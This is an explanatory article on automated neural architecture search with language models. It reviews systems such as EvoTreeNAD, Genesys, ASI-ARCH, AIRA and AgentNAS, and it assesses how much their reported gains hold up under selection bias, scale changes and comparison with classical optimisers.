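A design's own score is an imperfect guide to its value as a parent, because a mediocre design may need only one more change to become excellent and a very good one may have no room for improvement. EvoTreeNAD, which Yu and colleagues published in September 2026, therefore scores each design by how its whole family has done.

The system stores all designs in a family tree and limits how many children each can have, for example 15 for the empty root and seven for every other design. Each round starts at the root. If the root has room for another child, the system adds one. Otherwise, it moves to the child with the best family and checks for room there, repeating this until it finds a free place.

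A family consists of a design and all its descendants. Its value is the average score of the best 10 to 20% of its members, rounded up to at least one design. Yu and colleagues compare this rule with using the whole family's average score or its single best score.

Ranking families by average score penalises those with many failures, even if they also produce more very good designs. Suppose that a typical design scores 0.5, a very good one 0.9 and a failure 0.1. In family A, 15% of designs are very good and 30% fail. In family B, 5% are very good and 5% fail. Family A is three times as likely to produce a very good design, but a search that uses the average will choose B, because A averages 0.44 and B averages 0.50. The average of the best 20% is 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B, so Yu and colleagues' rule makes the better choice.

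In general, let *p* be the share of very good designs, with average score *μ*₊, and let *ℓ* be the share of failures, with average score *μ*₋. Every other design scores *r*₀. For a large family, the two values are:

Average of all = *r*₀ + (*μ*₊ − *r*₀)*p* − (*r*₀ − *μ*₋)*ℓ*

Average of the best fraction *τ* = *r*₀ + (*μ*₊ − *r*₀)*p*/*τ*

The second formula does not contain *ℓ*, so failures carry no penalty. This holds as long as the very good designs make up less than the fraction *τ* and the failures are too few for any to fall within that fraction. Ignoring failures makes sense in a search for one excellent design, because nobody has to use the bad ones. Failures still use computing time, which EvoTreeNAD limits by stopping a training run early when it falls well behind the best earlier runs.

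Judging each family by its single best score also ignores failures, but it makes every choice permanent. When a design has just reached its limit of children, none of them has descendants yet, so the search moves to the child with the highest score. That child's descendants can raise its family's maximum but never lower it, while the other children's families stop growing, so every later visit leads to the same child. Yu and colleagues prove that this is identical to greedy continuation, in which the system generates a fixed number of variants, keeps the best and never returns to the others. If the winner only had a lucky training run, the search cannot switch to another child.

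With the best-fraction rule, a family has to keep producing good designs to keep its high value. Suppose a child scores 0.9, its sibling scores 0.8, and every descendant of the better child scores 0.5. While the better child's family has five members or fewer, the best 20%, rounded up, is one design, so the family's value is 0.9, the same as if the rule used the maximum. The fifth descendant brings the family to six members. The best 20% is then two designs, which average (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70, so the search turns to the sibling. If the fraction were 10%, this would happen at 11 members.

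Yu and colleagues tested each rule on CIFAR-10 in three runs of 100 rounds. They also tried generating every design independently, with no parent designs. The figures are test accuracies after full training.

| Rule | Three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Best fraction of the family | 97.39%, 97.26%, 97.11% | 97.25% |
| Single best score (greedy continuation) | 96.34%, 96.92%, 97.06% | 96.77% |
| Independent designs | 96.94%, 96.59%, 96.60% | 96.71% |
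| Average of the whole family | 96.81%, 95.66%, 96.49% | 96.32% |

All three runs with the best-fraction rule beat all nine others, which would happen by chance once in 220 times if the rules were equally good. The margin was as small as 0.05 points, or five images out of 10,000. The whole-family average did worse than no evolution, so a poor selection rule may waste what the search learns from its history.

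The experiment supports the rule for image classifiers, but the mathematical results apply to an endless search with stable rates of success and failure. In a run of 100 rounds, many families stay so small that the best-fraction rule and the maximum hardly differ. Nobody has compared these rules in a search for language model architectures on the scale of Genesys or ASI-ARCH.

### One agent that keeps or discards each change

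Some searches keep no archive of possible parents. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, a case study from August 2026, Safdar and Saadeldin gave the whole research process to a single language model. The model proposed a change, wrote the code, trained the network and interpreted the result. If accuracy improved on the current best design, it kept the change. Otherwise it restored the old code and tried something else.

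The task was to improve an unusual image classifier whose attention compares channels (the features a network extracts from an image) rather than positions in the image. Over ten weeks, the agent ran about 100 experiments and used around 2,400 GPU-hours. People set the task, chose when to move to harder datasets and sometimes revised the instructions, but the agent decided what to try.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. The first change the agent kept produced 21.41 points of that gain, or about 80%. It added a feedforward sublayer, the small network that processes each token separately in a standard transformer. The starting design lacked this sublayer, so this large gain reflects the weakness of that design as much as the agent's ability.

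Progress slowed sharply after the first six experiments. Four of those six succeeded, with an average gain of 5.71 points. Five of the next seven succeeded, but with an average gain of only 0.32 points. Six of the following 29 succeeded, with an average gain of 0.17 points.

A keep-or-discard rule like this is a form of hill climbing, a simple search method that compares the current design with one variant and switches only if the variant scores higher. It works well until no single change improves the design, even if a much better design exists elsewhere. Suppose that a design has 90% accuracy, that change X alone lowers it to 89% and change Y alone lowers it to 89.5%, but that both together raise it to 92%. The agent tries and discards each change separately, so it never reaches 92%. An archive would keep the design with X, and a later round could add Y. Genesys and EvoTreeNAD can both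 continue from a design that is worse than the current best.

Safdar and Saadeldin believe the rule caused most, but not all, of the agent's caution. After a bold idea failed, the agent made several safe proposals in a row, even when its instructions allowed another bold one. Near the end, while working on ImageNet, it wrote in its notes that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" and then proposed another small variation. Only two of its 18 ImageNet experiments succeeded, raising accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%.

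The long plateau on CIFAR-10 ended after the team gave the agent access to research papers. The share of experiments that changed the code, and not just settings, rose from 5% to 76%, and the best accuracy rose from 95.10% to 96.59%. The success rate rose only from 36% to 38%. The team also allowed the agent to change the code and told it to base its ideas on published work, so the effect of the papers alone is unclear.

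The case study also suggests that choices made in small experiments may need to be rechecked at larger scale. The agent chose three training settings on CIFAR-10 and reused them without checking for a larger network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where they turned out to be wrong. For example, turning off mixup, a technique that trains on blends of two images, had gained 0.68 points on CIFAR-10, but turning it on gained 0.77 points on CIFAR-100. These were training settings rather than architectures, and the dataset had changed as well as the network.

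All of this comes from one run of one agent on one problem, and no comparison run used a different rule. A plateau alone is weak evidence against hill climbing, because new records become rarer in any search. If 100 results were independent random draws, the best would be among the first 20 one time in five. ASI-ARCH, which keeps a pool, had a similar plateau in one of two shorter reruns that Xu and colleagues report. Its best score did not change between the 20th and the 100th result, then rose before the 120th.

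Safdar and Saadeldin suggest four remedies as hypotheses to test: keeping a few rival designs, returning to earlier versions, combining ideas that failed separately, and requiring a completely new mechanism after a set number of experiments. A search with an archive can already do the first three, and Genesys's occasional designs from scratch come close to the fourth.

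## How good are the architectures these systems have found?

The best designs from Genesys and ASI-ARCH are about as good as strong human designs of the same size, or slightly better. Genesys's best design ties with a standard transformer. ASI-ARCH's best design beats the human-made DeltaNet by about one percentage point but trains more slowly. AIRA-Compose, a system from May 2026, has larger reported gains over a standard transformer, but its lead over the best hybrid designs is small. The largest models in these comparisons have about 3 billion parameters.

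### Genesys against five human designs

Cheng and colleagues compared the five best designs from their full run with five designed by humans: a GPT-style transformer, Mamba2, RetNet, TTT and RWKV7. RWKV7 is a newer version of RWKV6, which had served as a starting design. They trained every design at two sizes, with 125 million parameters on 25 billion tokens and with 350 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, then averaged accuracy over nine benchmarks.

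| Design | Origin | Average at 125 million | Average at 350 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geogate | Genesys | 57.66 | 61.81 |
| GPT | Human | 57.04 | 61.78 |
| Mamba2 | Human | 58.37 | 61.45 |
| RWKV7 | Human | 56.77 | 61.14 |
| HMamba | Genesys | 58.39 | 60.61 |
| HippoVQ | Genesys | 57.06 | 59.80 |
| RetNet | Human | 55.94 | 59.78 |
| TTT | Human | 55.66 | 59.71 |
| SRN | Genesys | 55.72 | 59.57 |
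| VQH | Genesys | 56.21 | 59.05 |

The paper's abstract reports a more impressive result, that the best designs outperform GPT, Mamba2 and others on six of nine benchmarks. To get this number, Cheng and colleagues compare the highest score among the five new designs on each benchmark with the highest among the five human designs. HMamba accounts for two of the six wins and the other four new designs for one each, so no single design comes close to winning six. If all ten designs were equally good and chance decided each benchmark, the new group would win 4.5 benchmarks on average, and six or more about a quarter of the time.

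Only Geogate beats the transformer on average score, and only by 0.03 points. Geogate is itself a transformer with a modified, gated form of attention. It scores higher than GPT on five benchmarks and lower on four.

Its lead depends on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. On MRPC, the paper's random baseline scores 31.62% and GPT scores 68.38%. These add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one model always answered "no" and the other always answered "yes". Without MRPC, GPT is ahead of Geogate by less than a hundredth of a point. Another of the nine benchmarks, WNLI, has only 71 questions. SRN's winning margin there is one and a half questions, so at least one printed score must be slightly off.

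As a group, the new designs averaged 57.01 at 125 million parameters, just above the human designs' 56.76. At 350 million parameters, they averaged 60.17, below the human designs' 60.77. HMamba, a variant of Mamba2, fell from first place to fifth.

The conditions also differed a little. Cheng and colleagues trained the new designs with Genesys's standard settings, and the human designs mostly with their developers' code and published settings. This could favour either side, since the developers had tuned their settings, though for other data, and Genesys had selected designs that did well under its own. Genesys also accepts models up to 20% larger or smaller than the reference transformer, not counting the parameters that represent individual tokens.

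So the results are best described as a tie. Matching a transformer at this size is still notable for new blocks written by language models from 2024. But Genesys started from good human designs and usually changed one part of them, so a new design could perform as well as the original as long as the change did no harm.

### ASI-ARCH's 105 "state-of-the-art" designs

ASI-ARCH narrowed its 1,773 candidates to about 150 for retesting at 340 million parameters, and 105 of these became the paper's "state-of-the-art" architectures.

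Here the term means only that each of the 105 designs had a lower training loss and a higher benchmark average than Gated DeltaNet when both had 340 million parameters and had trained on 1 billion tokens. This is a very short run, at about three tokens per parameter. The designs' leads in benchmark average range from 0.27 to 2.48 points. The 105 entries have only 100 distinct names, and Xu and colleagues note that entries with the same name have similar designs.

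Xu and colleagues tested the five finalists at 1.3 billion parameters on eight accuracy benchmarks from the search and six new ones. Lower perplexity is better.

| Design | Perplexity on WikiText | Search benchmarks | New benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 15.77 | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| HierGateNet | 16.65 | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 16.05 | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 |
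| PathGateFusionNet | 16.18 | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 |
| Mamba2 (human) | 16.66 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 16.26 | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |
| DeltaNet (human) | 17.00 | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet (human) | 16.84 | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |

All five finalists add extra paths alongside DeltaNet's memory, some of which process only nearby tokens, and learn how much each path should contribute for each token. In many such designs the contributions must sum to one, so giving more weight to nearby tokens means giving less to the long-range memory. FusionGatedFIRNet instead gives each path its own gate between 0 and 1, so several paths can stay fully open at once.

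FusionGatedFIRNet, the best of the five new designs, scores 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues correctly describe this as nearly three times Mamba2's gain, but Mamba2 gains only 0.34 points, so FusionGatedFIRNet leads it by 0.63 points. On average, the five designs score 0.56 points higher than DeltaNet.

The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the search benchmarks but by only 0.29 on the new ones. The search could have overfitted by favouring designs that happen to suit its own benchmarks, but Mamba2, which ASI-ARCH had no part in selecting, shows the same pattern. It beats DeltaNet by 0.71 points on the search benchmarks and trails it by 0.13 on the new ones. The finalists' lead over Mamba2 grows from 0.06 points on the search benchmarks to 0.42 on the new ones. DeltaNet may just be better at the new set, in which case the drop is little evidence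 of overfitting.

The new set is also noisy. One of its six benchmarks, QA4MRE-2011, has 120 questions, so two more correct answers on it would raise a model's average over the set by 0.28 points.

The perplexity results are more convincing, because they are averages over many tokens. All five finalists have lower perplexity on WikiText than all three human designs, although HierGateNet's is only 0.01 lower than Mamba2's. FusionGatedFIRNet's perplexity is 7% lower than DeltaNet's.

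### The cost of the extra paths

The finalists and the baselines were trained on the same number of tokens, but the finalists needed more time and memory than DeltaNet. DeltaNet processed 5,063 tokens per second in training, while the five finalists processed between 3,426 and 4,168, which is 18% to 32% slower. Their peak memory use was 16 to 23 GB, compared with 11 GB for DeltaNet. They were also 41% to 48% slower at processing a prompt.

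In the time the new designs took to train on 15 billion tokens, DeltaNet could have trained on 18 to 22 billion. The extra data would have improved DeltaNet, perhaps by enough to close part of the gap, but Xu and colleagues report no comparison at equal training time. They say the speeds are in the same practical range. That is fairer when the new designs are compared with Mamba2, which trains 12% slower than DeltaNet and processes prompts at about the same speed as the new designs. Better-optimised code might make the new designs faster, and Xu and colleagues list this as future work.

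Both ASI-ARCH and Genesys trained their models on sequences of about 2,000 tokens, so these results don't cover much longer texts, where alternatives to attention that need less compute would be most useful. Small architectural differences that hardly show up on short texts can have large effects on long ones.

### Why the best of many candidates looks better than it is

Suppose that 1,773 candidates are equally good, and that each measured score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of the 1,773 errors will be, on average, about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring candidate will look about 3.4 × 0.5 = 1.7 points better than it is. This gap grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 2.5 standard deviations for 100 candidates to 3.2 for 1,000.

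Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If true quality has standard deviation *q* and the error has standard deviation *e*, and both are normally distributed, the share of a candidate's lead over the average that one should expect to be real is

*q*² / (*q*² + *e*²)

If *q* and *e* are both 0.5 points, the share is one half. The best of 1,773 candidates would be a good design, but it would score 2.4 points above average when its true advantage was about 1.2 points.

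The simplest correction is to retrain the winner with a different random seed. The new run's error is independent of the luck that made the candidate win, and averaging four new runs halves that error. This is practical at small scale. Retraining ASI-ARCH's top 50 candidates three times each would take around 850 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what the first stage used.

Xu and colleagues instead ran the whole search twice more, for 120 results each, and the best scores of the two runs were within 3.4% of each other. This is evidence that the search makes similar progress each time, but not that a particular design would keep its lead if someone trained it again.

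Retraining also can't correct for luck in which questions were chosen. A design that happens to suit the 500 questions per benchmark that ASI-ARCH used in its first stage will probably score well on them again after retraining. Testing on new benchmarks corrects for this if they are large enough.

A test at larger scale requires a new training run, so it removes the luck of the first one, and it measures something closer to what people care about. But when a lead disappears, as HMamba's did, it is unclear whether the lead was luck or was real but limited to small models.

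Choosing the best design after the retest brings back some of the bias. The best of five equal designs looks about 1.16 standard deviations better than it is. Sampling error on QA4MRE alone contributes about 0.3 points of error to the 14-benchmark average. If the total error is 0.4 points, picking the best of five would inflate the winner's average by nearly 0.5 points, about half of FusionGatedFIRNet's lead over DeltaNet.

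The five designs' average gain of 0.56 points avoids this last bias, so it is a better estimate of what the search achieved. It still depends on a single reported result for DeltaNet, and an unlucky DeltaNet run would inflate all five gains. However, FusionGatedFIRNet also beat Gated DeltaNet by 2.77 points at 20 million parameters and by 1.92 at 340 million. With three good results, its whole advantage is unlikely to be luck.

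### What small models predict about larger ones

Among ASI-ARCH's 105 leading designs, benchmark scores at 20 million parameters had almost no correlation with scores at 340 million. The ten designs that scored highest at the smaller size beat Gated DeltaNet by an average of 2.96 points at that size. At the larger size, they beat it by an average of 1.35 points, the same as all 105 designs.

Training loss was somewhat more informative, mainly about weak designs. At 340 million parameters, the average design's loss was 0.05 below Gated DeltaNet's. The ten designs with the highest loss at 20 million parameters beat Gated DeltaNet by only 0.03 at 340 million, and the ten with the lowest loss at 20 million did no better than average.

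These figures leave out the weak designs that the small tests already removed. Among the survivors, though, exact ranks seem to mean little, so a search should test many of them at the next size, as ASI-ARCH did.

Even the human-designed baselines changed rank at a larger size. Gated DeltaNet beat DeltaNet by 0.94 points at 340 million parameters but lost to it by 0.58 at 1.3 billion, mostly because of a poor score on one benchmark, BoolQ. The 105 designs labelled "state of the art" earned that label by comparison with Gated DeltaNet, whose own lead didn't last. Yet four of the five finalists beat DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2 at 1.3 billion parameters, 65 times the size at which the search found them, so some of the improvement seems to carry over to larger models.

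Xu and colleagues also tested whether the ideas carry over to other kinds of models. ASI-ARCH summarised the patterns in its 105 designs as rules and used them to modify three human-made architectures at 340 million parameters. The average score rose by 2.05 points for GLA, a close relative of DeltaNet, but by only 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2, another efficient recurrent design. Xu and colleagues suggest that Mamba2 and HGRN2 were already highly optimised. The modified GLA (47.60) still scored slightly below the unmodified Mamba2 (47.84), so the rules may mostly have supplied something that GLA lacked. Chance could explain the two smaller gains, since the paper reports only a selected variant for each architecture.

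In *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures*, a separate team (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retrained 97 ASI-ARCH designs on a small text collection, once as ordinary networks and once as spiking networks, in which units communicate through on-or-off signals to save energy. A design's rank as one kind of network only modestly predicted its rank as the other. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.30, which means that about 65% of pairs of designs came out in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

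Zhao and colleagues then searched for spiking designs directly. Their best one, NeuroGate, reached a perplexity of 26.4 on the larger WikiText-103 collection, compared with 27.5 for an ordinary DeltaNet. They estimate that its arithmetic would use about a thirtieth as much energy as a standard transformer's.

### AIRA and the choice of baseline

*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin et al., 2026) describes two systems. In AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to search for good arrangements of known components such as attention and Mamba layers. The agents tested candidates with only millions of parameters, and the team then enlarged the best arrangements to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. This produced 14 architectures, some based on transformers (AIRAformers) and some on a mix of transformer and Mamba layers (AIRAhybrids).

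At 1 billion parameters, AIRAformer-D improved accuracy by 2.4% and AIRAhybrid-D by 3.8% over the architecture of Llama 3.2, a transformer that Meta released in 2024. These are the largest gains over a transformer in any of the three projects. But hybrids of this type were already strong before AIRA, so other hybrids make a better baseline for AIRAhybrid-D.

The benchmark-tracking site Wizwand lists results for both. In its *Question Answering and Reasoning on Downstream Average 0-shot* listing, AIRAhybrid-D has an average accuracy of 60.5%, compared with 60.3% for an approximation of Nemotron-2, Nvidia's hybrid, and 59.9% for the best hybrid from Composer, an earlier search framework that does not rely on language-model agents. A second version of AIRAhybrid-D scores 60.2%, so the gap between the two versions is larger than the first version's lead over the Nemotron-2 approximation.

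On another set of tests, in Wizwand's *Language Model Evaluation on DCLM Core*, Composer's hybrid comes first with 49.3, the best AIRAhybrid scores 49.1, and AIRAhybrid-D scores 48.5. The ranking depends on the test, although Pepe and colleagues write that their designs consistently outperform Composer's. Composer's gains over Llama 3.2 were of a similar size. *Composer* (Acun and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy improvements of up to about 2%, and lower loss at every size from 350 million to 8 billion parameters.

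Pepe and colleagues also compare how quickly the designs improve with scale. They report that AIRAformer-C scales 54% faster than Llama 3.2 and 71% faster than Composer's best transformer. They also report that AIRAhybrid-C scales 23% faster than Nemotron-2 and 37% faster than Composer's best hybrid. If these advantages continued at much larger sizes, they would matter more than a few points of accuracy at 1 billion parameters.

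However, a rate of improvement depends on differences between a few measurements, so small errors have a large effect. If a model's loss falls by 0.20 between two sizes, an error of 0.02 at either end changes the estimated rate by 10%. A design can also improve faster because it started from a worse position, and still be behind at every size that anyone has trained. The designs with the best scaling figures (marked C) are also not the ones with the headline accuracy gains (marked D).

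In the second system, AIRA-Design, 20 agents wrote new attention mechanisms and training scripts. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for long inputs, the best agent designs came within 2.3% of the human record for matching documents and within 2.6% for classifying text. One agent, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, also wrote a training script that beat the published record on the Autoresearch benchmark, where the goal is to reach the lowest loss in a fixed time. That result reflects the entire training process, not only the architecture.

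AIRA may be harder to test independently than Genesys or ASI-ARCH, whose teams published their code. Scripps AI Enablement's catalogue entry *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)* lists AIRA's code as not released.

Agents do not yet match the best human work across machine learning as a whole. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) compares methods designed by coding agents with the best human methods on six tasks, and the human methods have the best average rank. One agent running Opus scored 93.6% at recognising bird species, compared with 93.1% for the human method, and several agents beat the human method at labelling emotions in text. But on ETTh1, a forecasting task, the same Opus agent's error was 35% higher than the human method's.

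### The "AlphaGo moment"

The first version of the ASI-ARCH paper, from July 2025, was titled "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery". It compared the system's designs to Move 37, which astonished expert players when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played it in 2016. The paper reported 106 state-of-the-art designs and claimed to have found a scaling law for scientific discovery.

The revised version has a plainer title, reports 105 designs and drops the comparison with AlphaGo. It also adds new experiments. The two repeat searches and the comparison with OpenEvolve use DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did not exist in July 2025.

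The original comparison of ASI-ARCH to AlphaGo was a large overstatement. AlphaGo defeated one of the best Go players in the world, while ASI-ARCH's best design beats a small human-made model by about a point and uses more compute per token. Zhao and colleagues later discussed ASI-ARCH as one of several systems that search through code, and they used its designs as test material.

The supposed scaling law still holds in a weaker form. Xu and colleagues still report that the number of state-of-the-art designs rose almost in a straight line with the number of experiments, and take this as a sign that more computing reliably produces more discoveries. That is true in a limited sense, but the line would also be straight if the system learned nothing. With a fixed standard and a constant 6% chance of success, 1,773 attempts would produce about 105 successes at a steady rate. If the search were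 getting better at finding such designs, the line would curve upwards.

### Use in released models

No developer appears to have said publicly that a released frontier model uses an architecture from Genesys, ASI-ARCH or AIRA. This is only weak evidence that the most capable models don't use one, because their developers seldom publish the architectures. In the best-known case of such a system improving a commercial model, AlphaEvolve improved Gemini by writing faster code for an existing operation.

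Developers of open models adopt alternatives to the standard transformer. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models that combine Mamba and transformer layers, handle up to a million tokens, and generate text efficiently. Its introduction presents this architecture as faster at a given accuracy and does not credit an automated search. For developers to adopt a block discovered by such a search, someone would have to show that it keeps its advantage at a much larger size, on long texts and with equal compute.

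## What does the language model add to older search methods?

A language model mainly adds knowledge of published designs. It can quickly write a strong first design for an unfamiliar task, whereas older methods need a person to supply a search space. It is weaker at working through combinations and making small adjustments to settings, which older algorithms still do at least as well. Some of the best results so far come from combining language models with these algorithms.

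A good result from a system like Genesys doesn't by itself show what the language model adds, because the search algorithm or the large amount of computing time could also be responsible. During 2026, several teams ran comparisons that changed one of these three and held others fixed.

### A language model that builds the search space

AgentNAS, which Jeong and colleagues published in July 2026, gives the language model and the search algorithm separate jobs:

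1. The language model examines the data and proposes up to eight networks at a time, each with a training recipe (the learning rate, the length of training and so on). It sees their scores before it proposes more, and has at most 160 tries.
2. It then cuts the best network into up to 20 slots and writes up to eight interchangeable modules for each. One slot might hold a whole stage of the network. Others sit between stages and stay empty unless the search puts something there.
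3. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm, the one from Real and colleagues that removes the oldest network, tries combinations of modules. It also has at most 160 tries.

Twenty slots with eight possible modules each allow about 10¹⁸ combinations. In an early version, the language model made a slot for every operation, which allowed up to 10⁹⁰ combinations.

Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS on 17 tasks, with data such as photographs, heart signals and chess positions. On 11 of them, it beat the best published result they compared it with. The language model's own design, before any evolution, already did so on 10, and evolution added only the heart-signal task.

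On seven of the tasks, the language model received no name or description, only the shape of the data and the measure of success. It could analyse the data, but worked out the subject of only one task, the chess positions. AgentNAS still won three of the seven, so the model wasn't simply recalling the standard solution to a named problem.

The largest gain from evolution was on Spherical, a task with images projected onto a sphere, where the error fell from 45.08% to 38.71%. That run was lucky, since the average error over ten runs fell only from 47.42% to 45.21%. Jeong and colleagues ran six tasks ten times each and found a statistically significant gain on three. On the other three, the average error rose slightly.

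The full system also had twice as many tries as the language model alone, so some of the gain could come from the extra computing. To check, the team let three language models continue until they stopped improving, then compared using the next 160 tries for more proposals from the language model with using them for evolution over the slots. Evolution gave better results for several of the 18 pairs of task and model. The language models improved fast and then reached a plateau, like the agent in Safdar and Saadeldin's case study. Jeong and colleagues argue that this happens because each proposal is close to a fresh sample, so the model never systematically tests how several choices interact.

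### Starting from a human design instead

In another control, Jeong and colleagues replaced the language model's design with a standard published network. The language model still wrote the slots, and an evolutionary search explored them. They compared this setup with einspace, an older method that builds networks from basic operations according to a grammar. All figures are test errors, in percent except for Darcy Flow, a fluid simulation.

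| Task | Published network, no search | Same network, einspace search (500 tries) | Same network, slot search (160 tries) | Language model's own design (160 tries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 71.65 | 66.37 | 53.51 | 45.08 |
| NinaPro (muscle signals) | 7.13 | 6.37 | 6.68 | 8.35 |
| Darcy Flow | 0.073 | 0.014 | Out of memory | 0.005 |
| Language | 7.40 | 3.16 | 3.35 | 0.85 |
| CIFARTile (grids of photographs) | 52.87 | 39.35 | 21.99 | 11.20 |
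| Chesseract (chess positions) | 40.65 | 39.69 | 40.19 | 33.84 |

The language model's own design beat the slot search that started from a human design on four of the five tasks where both ran, with the same number of tries. The slot search used a third as many tries as einspace, but beat it by a wide margin on two tasks and was slightly behind on three.

Within the slots, random search did about as well as evolution, with each ahead on three of six tasks. On CIFARTile, random search reached an error of 11.28% after 160 tries in the slots, compared with 69.10% after 1,000 tries in einspace's search space. Much of the quality seems to come from the search space, as in Real and colleagues' experiments, but here a language model built that space.

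The search can only select from the alternatives that the language model writes. On Darcy Flow, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote several alternatives for the most important layer, but they all mixed information in the same way, so evolution had no different mechanism to select. Claude Opus 4.6 included an alternative that mixed information differently, and evolution selected it.

Writing good slots also seems harder than writing a good network. Jeong and colleagues tried five models: Sonnet, Opus, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. All five produced competitive networks, and Qwen's were better than Sonnet's on Spherical and CIFARTile. But some of Qwen's modules were defective, and evolution made its designs worse on five of six tasks. Haiku's slots for one of its Darcy Flow designs repeatedly failed the validity check.

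### How much of the gain is architecture?

A language model that chooses the training recipe along with the network can raise the score without improving the architecture. Jeong and colleagues therefore retrained AgentNAS's final networks with einspace's fixed recipe. The retrained networks still beat einspace's on four of six tasks, but often by a smaller margin than before.

On Spherical, einspace's network has an error of 66.37%. AgentNAS's network has an error of 58.83% with the same recipe and 38.71% with its own. The architecture alone accounts for about a quarter of the 28-point improvement, and the rest comes from the recipe or from how well the two fit together. On CIFARTile, where the corresponding errors are 37.24%, 17.99% and 8.48%, the architecture accounts for about two thirds of the improvement.

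The team also made the language model keep its first network and spend all 160 tries on the recipe. This helped on every task, but on five of the six it helped much less than changing both the network and the recipe. On Spherical, changing only the recipe cut the error from 77.32% to 68.41%, while the model reached 45.08% when it could change both.

### Autoresearch and the "autotune" objection

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is a much simpler loop that became a common test of how well agents do research. It has three main files. The first, which nobody may change, prepares the data and measures the result. The second holds the instructions, which a person writes. The third contains a small language model, its optimiser and its training loop, and the agent can edit anything in it. The agent tests each edit with a five-minute training run on one GPU, which allows about 12 experiments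 an hour. It keeps the edit if the result improves and discards it if not.

The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model would need to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better. Because the time is fixed, an edit can improve the score by making training faster, and the best design depends on the hardware. Karpathy warns that results from different machines are not comparable.

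According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made training a larger model 11% faster. Many gains on this task come from changing settings rather than adding new mechanisms. *AutoScientists* (2026) lists one chain of accepted changes by a team of agents that improved the score from 0.99476 to 0.97769 (lower is better). Halving the batch size produced more than half of that improvement. Removing one of the network's eight layers, which allowed more training steps in the time available, produced another 11% of it.

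A reader on the forum Hacker News asked Karpathy what the agent had done that an "autotune" system couldn't. Karpathy pointed to a second round, which cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 1.8 to 1.65 hours. The agent had done a lot of tuning, but it had also written new architecture code, some of which helped, including a "smear gate" and a "backout skip connection". But he had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, an existing project, so these additions are better evidence that it can adapt published ideas than that it can invent new ones.

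### Classical optimisers on the same task

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested the objection directly. They defined 14 adjustable settings in autoresearch's training file, including the number of layers and how far back attention reaches, and gave them to several classical optimisers. Two of these were:

- TPE, which divides past trials into good and bad ones and looks for settings that are common among the good and rare among the bad.
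- CMA-ES, which draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and keeps moving and stretching the distribution towards the best results.

Some of the language-model agents could change only the same 14 settings, while others could rewrite the whole file. The team also built a hybrid, Centaur. CMA-ES runs the search, but a language model is given its internal state and makes the choice in 30% of trials. Each method had 24 hours of training time, and the scores are averages over three runs.

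| Method | Can change | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Agent with Opus 4.6 | Whole file | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Whole file | 0.9814 |
| Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Whole file | 0.9826 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |

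The classical methods clearly beat the agent that was limited to the same 14 settings. With the smallest model, that agent barely explored, and its values for a typical setting had a standard deviation of less than 4% of the permitted range.

The comparison with agents that could edit the whole file is much closer. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing narrows the gap without closing it, but TPE's lead over Opus is only 0.0002. The standard deviation between runs was 0.0036 for CMA-ES and 0.0046 for the Qwen agent, so three runs are too few to establish a difference this small. The classical methods also had an advantage because people had already chosen which settings to vary and within what limits. An agent that rewrites code can break the program, and with one small Gemini model, 87% to 94% of the trials failed.

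Still, it is striking that access to the entire training file gave a frontier model no measurable advantage over a 2011 algorithm with no built-in knowledge of neural networks. The agents might have done better with tools and the ability to look up papers, which they lacked. Pepe and colleagues later reported a score of 0.968 for an agent running Opus 4.5, lower than any in the table, but scores are only comparable on the same hardware.

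### What a little knowledge does for an optimiser

Centaur's results suggest that an optimiser needs only a little of the language model's knowledge. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit a GPU, and switched to a form of attention that uses less memory. CMA-ES receives only scores, so it has no direct information about which batch sizes suit a GPU or which form of attention uses less memory.

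A Qwen model with only 0.8 billion parameters was enough for Centaur to beat every purely classical method. When that model made 10% of the choices instead of 30%, Centaur scored 0.9744 (lower is better), almost as good as with Opus. Giving the language model more control made the results worse. With the 27-billion-parameter model making 80% of the choices, Centaur scored 0.9902, much worse than CMA-ES alone.

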